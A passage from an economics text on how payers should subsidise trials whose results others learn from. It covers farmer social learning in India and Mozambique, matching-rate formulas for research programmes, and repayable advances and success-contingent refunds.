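Here ρ is the precision of the farmer's initial belief, S is the number of plots the farmer has already planted with the new seed, and S̄ is the average number the neighbours have planted. The weights ρ₀ and ρᵥ measure the information in the farmer's own plots and in the neighbours' plots. Each neighbour's plot counts for less because the farmer sees it less clearly, but there may be many neighbours. If ρ and ρ₀ are both 1 and there are no neighbours, the variance starts at 1 and falls to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 after one, two and three plots. The first plot therefore saves 0.5 on each later plot, the second 0.17 and the third 0.08. Unlike in the ten-firm example, each trial always adds less than the last, because small improvements in how to use a technology are worth having even when they don't change a yes-or-no decision. The saving applies to every later plot,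 so the same information is worth more to a larger farm.

Neighbours share weather, soil and pests, so they can have good years together without learning from each other. To account for this, Foster and Rosenzweig studied how profits on the same farm changed over time. They also used inherited property and past decisions to predict how much new seed a farmer would plant, so that one season's luck would not distort the estimate. A village's experience with the new seeds should not help farmers who don't grow them, so they used this as a check. The experience did seem to help those farmers in a simple comparison between farms, which suggested that the comparison was biased, but the effect vanished when they followed the same farms over time.

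Foster and Rosenzweig found that farmers' own experience and their neighbours' experience made the new seeds significantly more profitable. According to Olken, own experience mattered much more, and the two effects faded at a similar rate, as the model predicts. Farmers also waited for others to plant first. Rosenzweig reports that, among farmers with the same size of farm, those near large landowners, who were likely to plant the new seeds first, were less likely to start early. Foster and Rosenzweig concluded that farmers didn't fully consider how much the village would gain from learning when they chose how much to plant. In simulations of the model, learning from neighbours raised profits overall but slowed adoption.

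If a payer measures the spillover by comparing profits in villages where farmers learn from each other with profits in villages where they don't, the result is the value of learning minus the profits lost when farmers wait to adopt. A subsidy that persuades some farmers to plant early would recover part of those profits, so the comparison understates what the subsidy could achieve.

### A one-season subsidy in Mozambique

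Carter, Laajaj and Yang (2021), in *Subsidies and the African Green Revolution*, measured the effects of subsidising such trials. For the 2010–11 season, Mozambique's government offered maize farmers a single-use voucher for 73 per cent off a package of fertiliser and improved seed that normally cost $117. Two thirds of the farmers in the study had not used chemical fertiliser in the previous ten years, so they had a lot to learn from trying it.

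In part of Manica province, officials listed eligible farmers, and Carter and colleagues chose half of them by lottery. The researchers later found and surveyed 514 of these farmers, 247 winners and 267 losers, and followed them for the subsidised season and the two after it. They also asked the farmers which of the others they had talked to about farming in the season before the lottery. Because the lottery randomly determined how many of a farmer's contacts won, but not how many contacts the farmer had, the researchers could compare farmers with the same number of contacts but different numbers of winners among them.

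Winning a voucher raised maize yields by about 23 per cent on average in the subsidised season, and yields remained almost as high afterwards. Farmers with two or more winners among their contacts saw no statistically significant gain that season, but over the next two seasons their yields were about 49 per cent higher than those of similar farmers with fewer winning contacts. They also used more fertiliser and expected more from the package. The delay is consistent with farmers watching a harvest before trying the package themselves. Fertiliser sharing probably doesn't explain these gains, because only 1.4 per cent of farmers said they had sold any of the inputs and none said they had given any away.

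Carter and colleagues then subtracted the cost of the extra inputs and labour from the value of the extra maize and divided the result by the cost of the programme.

| Benefits per unit of programme cost | Subsidised season | Two later seasons | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a farmer's own voucher | 1.8 | 4.2 | 5.9 |
| From contacts' vouchers | 3.3 | 10.6 | 13.9 |
| Together | 5.1 | 14.7 | 19.8 |

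An evaluator who looked only at the winners in the subsidised season would have reported a ratio of 1.8. Following the winners for two more seasons raises the ratio to 5.9, and counting their contacts raises it to 19.8. Carter and colleagues emphasise the roughly tenfold increase overall, but only the increase from 5.9 to 19.8 comes from learning by others. That learning more than triples the ratio and accounts for 70 per cent of all the benefits.

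Knowing one voucher winner was associated with a modest increase in a farmer's later fertiliser use, and knowing two with a much larger one, but winners beyond the second added little. This suggests that farmers learned most of what there was to learn from the results of one or two nearby farms, and that a programme could have spread the same vouchers more thinly across villages without losing much of the spillover.

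Learning of this kind also happens in industry. *Social Learning among Urban Manufacturing Firms* reports an experiment that gave energy-saving motors to randomly chosen leather-goods firms in Dhaka, Bangladesh. Firms within 500 metres of a recipient learned about the motors and were more likely to adopt them. Counting the neighbours' gains significantly raised the benefit from each unit of public money.

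### How wrong the estimates can be

Estimates of spillovers are usually rough. In the Mozambican study, having two winning contacts raised later yields, but the 95 per cent confidence interval for the increase runs from about 15 to 150 per cent. The contacts' gains in the subsidised season, which contribute 3.3 to the ratio of 19.8, were not statistically distinguishable from zero. Household consumption also rose among farmers with winning contacts during that first season, before their yields had clearly improved, and Carter and colleagues could not explain why.

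Several errors make spillovers look too large. Olken warns that it is very hard to separate learning from shocks that neighbours share, and the Indian check shows that a simple comparison can find apparent learning among people who have nothing to learn. In Mozambique, officials picked farmers who were keen on modern methods, and 48 per cent of them used fertiliser on some crop, against less than 4 per cent of farm households nationally. Less enthusiastic farmers might take less notice of their neighbours' results, and in Kenya most neighbours took no notice.

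A subtler error is to value trials of untested technologies using only technologies that turned out to work. High-yielding seeds had already transformed farming in Asia by the time the Mozambican programme began, so the programme's benefits to others came from trials of a successful technology. A payer choosing among untested technologies also has to pay for the failures. In the ten-firm example, a technology that works passes the trial 80 per cent of the time, and each firm then gains 40, for an average gain of 32. Before anyone knows whether the technology works, the trial is worth only 8.2 to each firm. A payer who based its estimate on past successes would therefore value the trial at almost four times what it is worth.

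Other errors make spillovers look too small. Most studies follow only the people researchers can find, and only for a few years. Carter and colleagues counted no gains after the second unsubsidised season and none to farmers outside their sample, and they say including either would raise the ratio. The benefit of bad results is also easy to undercount, because people who avoid a mistake don't appear in the data as adopters. Yet bad results may be the ones others use most. Olken notes that pineapple growers in Ghana adjusted their fertiliser use in response to neighbours' results, especially bad ones.

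An error in estimating a trial's value matters most when the estimate is close to the trial's cost. The winners' first-season gains alone were 1.8 times the cost of the Mozambican programme, so on these figures no error in measuring what their neighbours learned could make it a bad investment. The ten-firm trial, by contrast, would cost slightly more than it is worth if its true value to the firms were 40 per cent below the estimate of 82.

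## Setting the subsidy rate

In the ten-firm example, a trial that cost 50 was worth 82, of which 8.2 went to the firm that ran it and 73.8 to the other nine. A payer could give the firm running the trial a flat payment of 73.8, or it could refund a share of the trial's cost, known as the matching rate. The right rate is the share of the value that goes to the other firms, which is 73.8/82, or 90 per cent. The firm then pays a tenth of the cost and receives a tenth of the value, so it runs the trial whenever the cost is below 82. The flat payment leads to the same decision, but it costs the payer 73.8 instead of 45 and leaves the firm 32 better off instead of 3.2.

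The subsidy is harder to set for a research programme than for a single trial, because the firm may spend money for years without knowing whether its goal is possible, and it becomes less confident as time passes. Besanko and colleagues worked out the subsidy for such programmes, distinguishing "if" uncertainty (whether a breakthrough is possible at all) from "when" uncertainty (how long it will take if it is).

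### A programme that may be impossible

The formulas use these symbols, some of which had other meanings in the slot-machine model:

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| c | Cost of a year of research at full effort | 5 |
| L | Yearly rate of success if the project is viable | 0.1 |
| P | Prize: the firm's total profit from a breakthrough | 100 |
| B | Benefit of a breakthrough to consumers, beyond what they pay | 300 |
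| m | Matching rate | |
| g | Shadow cost of public funds: the loss to society from raising one unit of public money, beyond the unit itself | 0, then 0.3 |
| N | Number of firms | 1, then 4 |
| k | Share of the prize that each losing firm receives | 0.2 |
| r | Yearly interest rate | 0.05 |

A viable project with L = 0.1 takes ten years on average to succeed. As in the slot-machine model, the odds that the project is viable fall to e^(−LT) times their initial value after T years of research without success. A firm that starts with a belief of 0.6 that its project is viable has odds of 1.5, and after four years without success its belief is about 0.5.

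Suppose the firm's current belief is p. Another short period of research costs c per year and succeeds at a rate of pL per year, so it is worth pLP per year to the firm. The firm continues as long as pLP is greater than c. Its abandonment threshold is therefore

c / (LP).

The firm doesn't need to look further ahead because failure can only lower its belief, so research that isn't worth its cost today won't be worth it tomorrow. The interest rate doesn't appear in the formula because a success ends the research and P already includes all the profits that follow. In the slot-machine game, by contrast, a success started a stream of income, so players had a reason to continue even when they expected to earn less during the next second than it cost to play.

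Society also gains B from a breakthrough, so research is worth its cost to society until the belief falls to

c / (L(P + B)).

A payer that refunds a share m of the cost lowers the firm's cost to (1 − m)c and its threshold to (1 − m)c/(LP). The firm stops at the same point as society if 1 − m = P/(P + B), which gives

m = B / (B + P).

The refund rate is again the share of the value that goes to others. In the example, the firm's threshold is 5/10 = 0.5 and society's is 5/40 = 0.125, so the payer should refund 75 per cent of the cost. The next table shows the effect on a firm with an initial belief of 0.6. The amounts are averages, without interest.

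| | No subsidy | 75 per cent refund |
|---|---|---|
| Belief at which the firm stops | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| Years before it stops, if no success comes | 4.1 | 23.5 |
| Chance of a breakthrough | 20% | 54% |
| Research spending | 18.1 | 74.2 |
| Paid by the firm | 18.1 | 18.5 |
| Paid by the payer | 0 | 55.6 |
| Firm's net gain | 1.9 | 35.7 |
| Society's net gain | 61.9 | 143.0 |

The firm spends almost the same amount of its own money with or without the subsidy, but the subsidy makes that money last much longer. The subsidy also makes the firm much better off, partly because the payer refunds costs in the first four years, when the firm would have done the research anyway.

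### Why the payer need not know how hopeful the firm is

A Pigouvian subsidy would pay the firm pLB per year. This is 18 a year at a belief of 0.6, more than three times the cost of the research, and falls to 3.75 a year at a belief of 0.125. To set this payment, the payer would have to know the firm's belief at every moment. A 75 per cent refund is always 3.75 a year, which equals the Pigouvian payment only at a belief of 0.125. But the exact size of the payment matters only at that belief. At higher beliefs the firm should continue, and less than the Pigouvian payment is enough to keep it going.

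With the refund, the firm bears a quarter of the cost and receives a quarter of the benefit, whatever it believes. It therefore wants to continue exactly when society would want it to. Besanko and colleagues assume that the payer doesn't know how hopeful the firm is and cannot assign probabilities to the firm's possible beliefs, as may happen in a new field where experts disagree. If public money has no shadow cost, this ignorance doesn't matter, because the payer would choose the same rate if it learned the firm's belief.

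The rate doesn't depend on c or L either. The payer needs to know only the ratio of B to P, and a rough estimate may be enough. Suppose the payer believes that B is 300 and sets the rate at 75 per cent, but B is really 150 and the right rate is 60 per cent. The firm then continues until its belief falls to 0.125, although it should stop at 0.2, and society's average gain is 61.5 instead of 64.2. If B is really 600, the firm stops too early and the gain is 306 instead of 311. These losses are small because an error in the rate only adds or removes research that is close to breaking even. They would be larger, relative to the gain, for a firm whose starting belief was close to the threshold.

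### When public money has a cost

Taxes discourage work and investment, so raising 1 unit of public money costs society more than 1. With a shadow cost g of 0.3, it costs 1.3. Each unit refunded to the firm is therefore a transfer from taxpayers plus a net loss to society of 0.3.

Besanko and colleagues show how to adjust the rate. Another year of research at belief p is worth pL(P + B) to society and costs c plus the loss gmc on the refund. The payer wants the firm to stop when the two are equal, and the firm stops when pLP equals (1 − m)c. Both happen at the same belief if

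m = B / (B + (1 + g)P).

With g = 0.3, the rate is 300/430, or about 70 per cent, and the firm stops at a belief of about 0.15 instead of 0.125. If it starts at a belief of 0.6, it stops after about 21 years of research without a success, instead of 23.5. As g grows, the rate falls towards zero.

Unlike the 75 per cent rate, this rate isn't best for every belief. If the firm is certain that the project is viable, it will continue without help until it succeeds, so any subsidy wastes public money. If it thinks the chance of viability is 0.3, it won't start without a subsidy. The payer therefore cannot choose the best rate without knowing the firm's belief. The table gives society's average net gain for several starting beliefs, again without interest.

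| Firm's starting belief | No subsidy | 70 per cent refund | 90 per cent refund | Best matching rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0 | 0 | −29.9 | Any up to 70% |
| 0.30 | 0 | 22.4 | −4.7 | 68% |
| 0.60 | 61.9 | 128.0 | 109.7 | 64% |
| 0.95 | 307.6 | 305.4 | 300.1 | 25% |
| 1.00 | 350.0 | 339.5 | 336.5 | None |

Besanko and colleagues use the max-min rule for a payer that cannot even guess the belief. The payer picks the policy whose worst possible result is best. Offering no subsidy can never leave society worse off than if there had been no research, so its worst result is zero. A 90 per cent refund can lose 29.9 or more, because it keeps firms working on projects with little chance of success. Any rate above 70 per cent can produce a loss for the same reason, though the loss is small if the rate is only slightly higher than that. A fixed annual grant produces a loss if the project turns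 out to be impossible. The rule therefore allows only matching rates from 0 to 70 per cent.

The range includes offering no subsidy, so the max-min rule gives a payer no reason to subsidise research. Besanko and colleagues choose the top of the range because it also prevents firms from stopping too soon. Comparing the payer's result with that of the best rate for each belief gives a stronger reason. In the example, a payer that offers 70 per cent does at most 10.5 worse than the best rate, when the firm is certain of success. A payer that offers nothing can do as much as 88 worse, when the firm's belief is 0.5 and it is just unwilling to start.

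Payers usually have some idea of how optimistic applicants are. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments*, study a regulator that can assign probabilities to the developer's possible beliefs. The developer tests a product in stages, chooses the size of each stage and may give up at any point. Once the accumulated evidence passes a fixed standard, the regulator approves the product and refunds a share of the developer's trial costs. Over some ranges, raising the share costs the regulator more without changing the developer's plans. The best share is therefore one at which the developer is just willing to switch to a better plan, and a computer can search for it.

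In simulations based on antibiotic data, the scheme raised social benefit by more than 35 per cent compared with standard single-stage trials. Part of this gain may come from testing in stages rather than from the subsidy. Artola Velasco and colleagues also leave the developer's costs and profits out of their measure of social benefit, so they count the whole refund as a loss, while Besanko and colleagues count only its shadow cost.

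### Several firms in the same race

Suppose now that N firms pursue the same breakthrough. The winner gets P and each other firm gets kP, perhaps because it can imitate the winner or because the winner's patent eventually expires. A breakthrough is worth B + P + (N − 1)kP to society. With four firms and k = 0.2, this value is 300 + 100 + 60 = 460, and society should continue until the belief falls to 5/46, or about 0.11.

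As in the slot-machine model, rivals without a subsidy stop at the same belief as a lone firm, 0.5, but slow down before they reach it. With an interest rate of 5 per cent and a starting belief of 0.6, each of four rivals works at only about 16 per cent of full effort. Together, they do less than two thirds of the research a lone firm would do.

A refund makes research cheaper, so firms keep researching at lower beliefs, but it cannot fully solve this problem. Just above the new threshold, there is still a range of beliefs in which each firm would do the research if it were alone but prefers to wait when there are other firms. Besanko and colleagues remove this range by also paying each firm a flat rkP a year until someone makes the breakthrough. In the example, this is 0.05 × 0.2 × 100 = 1 a year.

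The flat payment works because a breakthrough ends it. When a rival wins, a losing firm receives kP, which is 20, but loses a payment of 1 a year, which is also worth 20 at an interest rate of 5 per cent. The firm therefore gains only from its own breakthrough, so it works at full effort for as long as the research is worth its cost to the firm. A lone firm shouldn't get a flat payment, because it has no rival to wait for and would stop sooner to avoid losing the payment.

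A firm that wins also loses the flat payment, so its own gain from success is (1 − k)P, or 80 in the example. To make it stop when society would, the payer refunds

m = (B + NkP) / (B + P + (N − 1)kP),

which is 380/460, or about 83 per cent. The four firms then work at full effort until the belief falls to 0.11, which takes a little over six years from a starting belief of 0.6.

If k stays at 0.2, the rate rises to 86 per cent with ten firms and to 97 per cent with a hundred, because each firm's share of the total gain shrinks. More competition therefore calls for a higher refund. If P falls as more firms compete, the flat payment falls too, and the payer relies even more on the refund. The model does not account for the fact that a firm that gets back 97 per cent of its costs has little reason to keep them down.

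The flat payment is expensive if the project turns out to be impossible, because the breakthrough never comes and the payer has to keep paying the four firms long after they have stopped work. Those payments are worth 80 in total. The payer can't avoid this by stopping the payments when the firms give up, because firms close to giving up would then have little to lose from a rival's success and would start waiting again. The payments only transfer money, so society loses nothing if public money has no shadow cost, but it loses 24 if the shadow cost is 0.3.

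The max-min rule therefore rejects the flat payment and leaves only a refund, which can be as high as

m = (B + (N − 1)kP) / (B + (N − 1)kP + (1 + g)P).

This is 360/490, or about 73 per cent, in the example. The free-rider problem remains, but it matters less with the subsidy. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, the firms now work at full effort until their belief falls to about 0.165, and slow down only between that belief and 0.133, when the project is already doubtful. Besanko and colleagues found no general formula for how far a refund moves the point at which firms slow down, so this result may not hold for other values.

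A payer can also let the firms decide together how much research to do. A consortium of the four firms would gain P + (N − 1)kP = 160 from a breakthrough, whichever member made it, so no member would have a reason to wait for the others. The consortium would also need a smaller refund than a firm acting alone, because it would keep a larger share of the total gain.

| | Rate when g = 0 | Flat payment per firm when g = 0 | Belief at which firms stop | Highest max-min rate when g = 0.3 | Belief at which firms stop |
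|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four rivals | 83% | 1 a year | 0.109 | 73% | 0.133 |
| Consortium of the four | 65% | None | 0.109 | 59% | 0.128 |

With a shadow cost, the consortium continues longer than the rivals do, never slows down, and costs the payer less per unit of research. Besanko and colleagues conclude that governments should consider allowing such cooperation. Their comparison assumes B stays the same. If firms that cooperate in research also cooperate on prices, consumers gain less from the breakthrough and the consortium loses some or all of its advantage. Firms may also choose not to cooperate, as in the Gulf.

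### When firms can investigate before they commit

In these calculations, the firm learns only by doing the research that the payer subsidises. Real firms also study a technology before investing in it, by hiring experts or analysing the market, and a payer often can't check how much they study it. Colombo, Femminis and Pavan (2025), in *Investment Subsidies with Spillovers and Endogenous Private Information*, ask what subsidy would make firms both study the technology enough and act well on what they find.

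In the model, many firms decide at the same time whether to invest in a new technology. The technology's value depends on economic conditions that nobody knows yet, and each firm that invests makes it more productive for the others. Every firm gets some private evidence about these conditions and can pay for better evidence.

If the quality of the evidence is fixed, a constant subsidy is enough. It should equal the benefit to others expected by the marginal firm, which is undecided about running the trial. Similarly, the matching rate needs to be right only for a firm at that threshold. But a constant subsidy fails when firms choose how much evidence to gather.

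Suppose a firm is considering a technology and conditions are equally likely to be good or bad.

| | Good conditions | Bad conditions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm's gain from investing, without a subsidy | 5 | −25 | −10 |
| Benefit to others | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Total gain to society | 35 | −15 | 10 |
| Firm's gain with a constant subsidy of 20 | 25 | −5 | 10 |
| Firm's gain with a subsidy equal to the benefit to others | 35 | −15 | 10 |

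With a constant subsidy of 20, the firm invests, which is the right choice if it can't learn more first. Now suppose it could pay 5 to learn the conditions before deciding. Half of the time, this would prevent an investment that loses society 15, so the information is worth 7.5 to society. The same investment would lose the firm only 5, because the constant subsidy protects it from most of the cost of a mistake. The information is therefore worth only 2.5 to the firm, which invests without buying it. If the payer instead pays 30 in good conditions and 10 in bad ones, the firm's gains match society's, and it buys the information.

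Colombo and colleagues prove that, in their model, the subsidy has to vary with economic conditions when firms gather information that the payer can't verify. If it always equals the benefit to others, it gives firms the right incentive to gather information and to use it. The payer also needs a separate subsidy on sales to correct for firms' market power.

The benefit of a firm's investment to others depends on how many firms invest as well as on conditions. If the payer knows what information costs firms, it can predict how many will invest under each set of conditions, and the subsidy can depend on conditions alone. If it doesn't know, it has to wait until it sees total investment, then pay each investing firm the benefit to others that an additional investment turned out to have. The payer still has to know how the spillover works, but it can let firms decide how much information to acquire.

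A constant refund has a similar weakness. Under the 75 per cent rate, the lone firm receives a quarter of society's gain and bears a quarter of the research costs that the payer can verify, so it values a preliminary study at a quarter of what the study is worth to society. If the payer can't verify the study and the firm has to pay all of it, the firm will study too little and may start programmes that a study would have shown to be hopeless. One remedy is to refund 75 per cent of the cost of preliminary studies that the firm can document. The firm then commissions a study whenever it is worth its cost.

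Colombo and colleagues study spillovers from production and deliberately exclude firms learning from one another's results. The firms in their model all invest at the same time, so none can wait for information. Their result is a good reason to doubt constant subsidies, but it doesn't provide a rate for trials that benefit others mainly through what they reveal.

### Limits of the formulas

Besanko and colleagues assume that every firm sees a breakthrough at once and that rivals always share the same belief. If firms can't see each other's results, there may be no shortage of research to correct, as in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, and a payer that applied the subsidy formula could fund research that is not worth its cost.

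The rates and payments stay the same throughout the programme. Besanko and colleagues defend this by noting that the payer learns little over time, since a firm that is still working reveals only that its belief is above its threshold. But they leave open whether a rate that changes over time might do better when public money is costly. They suggest that a deadline for the subsidy could make firms work harder, but doubt that a deadline alone would be enough when consumers receive much of the benefit.

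In the model, confidence in a project falls steadily until a success settles the question. In a real programme, an encouraging partial result can make a firm more hopeful, so it may have good reason to continue a project that has just failed to pay for itself. The threshold formulas leave out the value of such results, so using them may lead both the firm and the payer to stop too soon.

In the model, only a breakthrough benefits anyone. If a trial's failure could also stop others from adopting something useless, a payer who uses B/(B + P) would leave out that benefit and set the rate too low. The simpler rule from the start of this section, which divides the value to others by the total value, can include it.

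The payer has to estimate both B and P, and the firm usually knows more about P. The firm has a reason to understate its prize, because the subsidy rate rises as P falls. If it convinced the payer that P was 50 instead of 100, the rate would rise from 75 to 86 per cent and the firm would carry on until its belief had fallen to about 0.07.

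## Choosing the form of payment

A payer can subsidize a trial by refunding a share of its costs, giving a grant, lending money, or paying only if the trial succeeds. These forms divide the risk differently and require the payer to check different things. Some can make a firm stop its trials sooner than it would have without the subsidy.

| Form | Who bears the risk of failure | What the payer must observe | What the firm is tempted to do | When it suits |
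|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching share | Both, in proportion to their shares | Spending on the trial | Count other costs as trial costs | The payer can audit spending but doesn't know how hopeful the firm is |
| Grant earmarked for a minimum of trials | The payer for the minimum, the firm for the rest | That the firm does the minimum | Do only the minimum | Rivals are waiting for each other |
| Unrestricted grant | The firm, while the payer may get no trials at all | Whether a breakthrough has happened | Spend the money elsewhere | Rivals are waiting for each other and public money is cheap |
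| Tax credit | Both, as with a matching share | Spending, through the firm's tax return | Relabel ordinary spending as research | Many firms run trials with similar spillovers |
| Loan forgiven on failure | Mostly the payer | Whether the trial succeeded | Make little effort, or hide a success | The payer can't tell which firms need help but can observe effort |
| Refund paid on success | The firm | Spending, and whether the trial succeeded | Keep going to recover past costs | Effort is hard to observe and failures teach others little |

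A tax credit works like a matching share that any eligible firm can claim. The United States gives one for clinical tests of drugs for rare diseases. No official has to choose between projects, but the rate is the same for every trial, however much other firms learn from it. A firm that owes no tax also has to wait for the money, unless the government pays the credit in cash. In the United States, it can use the credit against later tax bills for up to 20 years. The delay matters because many firms that run risky trials are young and make no profit.

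### Grants that make a lone firm give up sooner

The lone firm in the last section spends 5 a year on research at full effort, and a breakthrough is worth 100 to it. Without a subsidy, it stops when its belief that the project is viable falls to 0.5. Suppose a payer has 1 a year to spend on this firm. The payer could refund 20 per cent of the firm's costs or pay an unrestricted grant of 1 a year until a breakthrough. It could also earmark the grant, so that the firm receives it only if it spends at least 1 a year on the project, which is a fifth of full effort.

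Besanko and colleagues worked out how each form changes the firm's abandonment threshold. With these numbers, their formula gives the following results.

| Subsidy of 1 a year | Belief at which the firm stops spending its own money | What a firm with a starting belief of 0.6 does, if no success comes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | Works at full effort for 4.1 years |
| Matching share of 20 per cent | 0.4 | Works at full effort for 8.1 years |
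| Unrestricted grant | 0.625 | No research |
| Earmarked grant | 0.7 | Only the minimum |

A breakthrough ends the unrestricted grant, which is worth 20 to the firm at a 5 per cent interest rate. The firm's net gain from success is therefore 80, and the threshold rises to 5/(0.1 × 80) = 0.625.

The earmarked grant pays for research that the firm would otherwise have to fund itself. At a fifth of full effort, a viable project succeeds at a rate of 0.02 a year. If the project is viable, the prospect of winning the prize through grant-funded research is worth 100 × 0.02/(0.02 + 0.05) = 28.6 to the firm. An immediate breakthrough brings 100 but ends that prospect, so it leaves the firm only 71.4 better off.

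If s is the yearly grant and z is the minimum effort it requires, as a share of full effort, the general formula is

threshold = (1 − m)c / [L × (P − (s − cz)/r) × r/(r + Lz)].

The term s − cz is the part of the grant the firm can spend as it likes. A higher matching rate m lowers the threshold, while a higher s or z raises it.

The forms also differ in what the payer spends after the firm gives up. A matching share costs nothing once the firm stops spending. With the unrestricted grant, the payer keeps paying but gets no research, and with the earmarked grant it keeps paying for the minimum research, however hopeless the project has become. Real grants usually have an end date, which limits both the cost and the firm's reason to go slowly. Besanko and colleagues also suggest paying lump sums when a firm reaches a target, such as a prototype. They warn that the right targets would probably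 depend on how hopeful the firm is, which the payer doesn't know.

### Why rivalry changes the answer

In the last section's example with four rivals, each losing firm gains 20 from a rival's breakthrough, which gives it a reason to wait. The unrestricted grant of 1 a year removes that reason, because a rival's breakthrough also ends the grant.

An earmarked grant can do the same for less money. Suppose each firm receives 0.625 a year and must work at one eighth of full effort. If the project is viable, the free research by all four firms is worth 20 to each of them. A rival's breakthrough brings a losing firm 20 but ends the free research, so the firm gains nothing by waiting for it. The payer spends 0.625 per firm instead of 1 and gets some research in return. However, the firms must keep doing the minimum after the project stops being worthwhile, whereas an unrestricted grant lets them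 stop.

The earmarked grant also discourages a firm's own spending less when the firm has rivals, because free research is worth less to a firm if a competitor may win the prize first. If the minimum is a fifth of full effort, a lone firm stops spending its own money at a belief of 0.7, while four rivals stop at about 0.66.

Both grants that stop the waiting also raise the threshold from 0.5 to 0.625, so firms that start with a belief of 0.6 would spend none of their own money. With either grant, the payer has to add a matching share to bring the threshold back down.

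### Loans when the payer can't tell who needs help

A matching share pays the same amount to a firm that needs it and to one that would have run the trial anyway. Suppose again that a trial costs 10 and a success is worth 25 to firm A and 25 to firm B. Firm A runs the trial unaided if the chance of success is above 0.4. The trial is worth running for the two firms together if the chance is above 0.2. The payer therefore wants to help only when the chance is between 0.2 and 0.4, but the payer, unlike firm A, doesn't know the chance.

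Meunier and Ponssard (2023), in *Green industrial policy, information asymmetry, and repayable advance*, asked whether the payer should reward success or failure. A repayable advance is a loan that the firm repays only if the project succeeds, so an interest-free advance amounts to a payment for failure. The table shows three subsidies that are each just large enough to persuade a firm with a 0.3 chance of success to run the trial.

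| Form | Amount | Average paid to a firm with a 0.3 chance | Average paid to a firm with a 0.8 chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant, or a 25 per cent matching share | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Payment on success | 8.33 | 2.5 | 6.67 |
| Interest-free loan, forgiven on failure | 3.57 | 2.5 | 0.71 |

The firm with a 0.8 chance of success would have run the trial without help, so any subsidy it receives is wasted. It seldom fails, so a payment for failure gives it the least on average. Meunier and Ponssard proved that if firms can't influence their chances of success, paying only for failure is the cheapest way to get a given set of trials to run.

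If the payer knows a firm's chance of success but can't see how hard the firm works, the payer should instead pay only for success, because paying for failure rewards a firm for not trying. If the payer knows neither, the best form of payment depends on how much firms' chances differ. Meunier and Ponssard found that the payer should still reward only failure if every chance of success from 0 to 1 is equally common. If the firms' chances are all similar, the payer gains less from telling them apart, and rewarding success works better.

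#### The high-interest loan

Lach, Neeman and Schankerman (2021), in *Government Financing of R&D*, arrive at a more extreme version of the loan. In their model, an entrepreneur can seek money from private investors, who know the project's chance of success, or from the government, which doesn't but has an estimate of the project's benefit to others. The government sets the interest rate and the share of the cost the entrepreneur must cover, and the entrepreneur repays the loan only if the project succeeds.

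When the government can observe effort, the best loan requires almost no money from the entrepreneur and has an interest rate that takes almost all of the return from a success. Lach and colleagues call this a zero-liability contract, because the entrepreneur loses almost nothing if the project fails.

In the example, the payer could lend firm A 9.9 of the 10 that the trial costs and ask for 24.5 back if it succeeds. Firm A puts up 0.1 and keeps 0.5 after a success, so the loan is worth taking only if the chance of success is above 0.2. Above about 0.4, firm A does better by paying for the trial itself and keeping the whole 25. The loan therefore attracts almost exactly the trials that the payer wants to support. For a trial with a 0.3 chance, the payer gets back 7.35 on average and loses 2.55, which is close to the smallest subsidy that could work. With a shadow cost of 0.3, the lower limit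 should be about 0.23 instead of 0.2, and the payer can raise the limit to that level by asking firm A to contribute slightly more.

These terms are the opposite of common practice. Lach and colleagues note that government research loans typically charge zero or negative interest and require a substantial contribution from the firm. Such loans appeal most to firms that expect to succeed and have their own money, and these firms are the least likely to need help.

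The high-interest loan depends on a good estimate of what a success is worth to the firm. If a success were worth 30 instead of 25, firm A would keep 5.5 after repaying and would apply even with a 0.02 chance of success. If it were worth 24, firm A would never apply. Lach and colleagues show that when the government doesn't know the private return, the best policy is still at most two loan contracts, but their terms must allow for that uncertainty.

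The loan also leaves the firm little reason to make an effort. Suppose firm A could spend another 1 on preparation to raise its chance of success from 0.3 to 0.4. The higher chance would be worth 2.5 to a firm that kept the full 25, but only 0.05 to a firm that kept 0.5. Lach and colleagues find that when the government can't observe effort, it may need to offer a loan with a lower interest rate and require a larger contribution from the firm. The best policy offers at most two loans, this one and the zero-liability one, and under a mild condition it offers only one of them. The choice depends on the benefit to others and the cost of public funds.

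In simulations by Lach and colleagues, the best loan policy raises welfare by 1.73 to 2.42 per cent, compared with 1.22 per cent for the best research subsidy in a separate macroeconomic study. The two models are very different, so the comparison is only a rough guide. They assume that private investors judge each project's chances correctly. If investors turn down good projects by mistake, some trials with a high chance of success would need public help too.

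Governments already use loans of this kind, though with softer terms. European governments have long financed new aircraft with money that the manufacturer repays out of sales, and the French environment agency ADEME has used repayable advances for green technologies. The payer must be able to recognise a success, because a firm with a loan has a reason to claim that its project failed. Meunier and Ponssard found that paying for failure remains the best form when firms can't influence their chances and the payer observes the outcome imperfectly, though it works less well if the payer mistakes some successes for failures.

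Both models assume that a failed project benefits nobody else. When other firms learn from failures, a loan forgiven on failure has a further advantage, because it pays for trials that produce only information. The payer can then require the firm to publish its results before forgiving the loan.

### Refunds paid only on success

At the other extreme, the payer can pay nothing unless the trial succeeds. Besanko and colleagues note that a lone firm would make the right decisions if a successful firm received the whole benefit to consumers. In the example, this prize is 300 and would cost the payer about 163 on average, compared with 55.6 for the matching share that leads to the same research. They think such a prize is most feasible when the government is the only customer, as in defence.

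Artola Velasco and colleagues propose a cheaper version, in which a regulator refunds part of a developer's trial costs only if it approves the drug. The developer runs up to a fixed number of trials in sequence, and after each one both sides see how many patients recovered.

The evidence rule has to allow for repeated testing. With an ordinary significance test, a developer could keep adding patients until a lucky run produced a pass. Artola Velasco and colleagues instead give each trial a score, multiply the scores together, and approve the drug when the product reaches 20. This limits the chance of ever approving a drug that is no better than the benchmark to 5 per cent, whenever the developer chooses to stop. If the benchmark is a recovery rate of 50 per cent, the rule amounts to

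recoveries − 0.62 × patients ≥ 3,

counted over all the trials so far. A first trial with 79 patients would therefore need 52 recoveries.

#### Finding the best share

For any fixed plan, the developer's expected profit rises linearly with the refund share. The slope is the developer's expected spending in the cases that end in approval. Suppose a cautious plan earns 10 without a refund and has a slope of 20, while a persistent plan earns 8 without a refund and has a slope of 40. The developer prefers the cautious plan until the share reaches (10 − 8)/(40 − 20) = 10 per cent, and the persistent plan after that.

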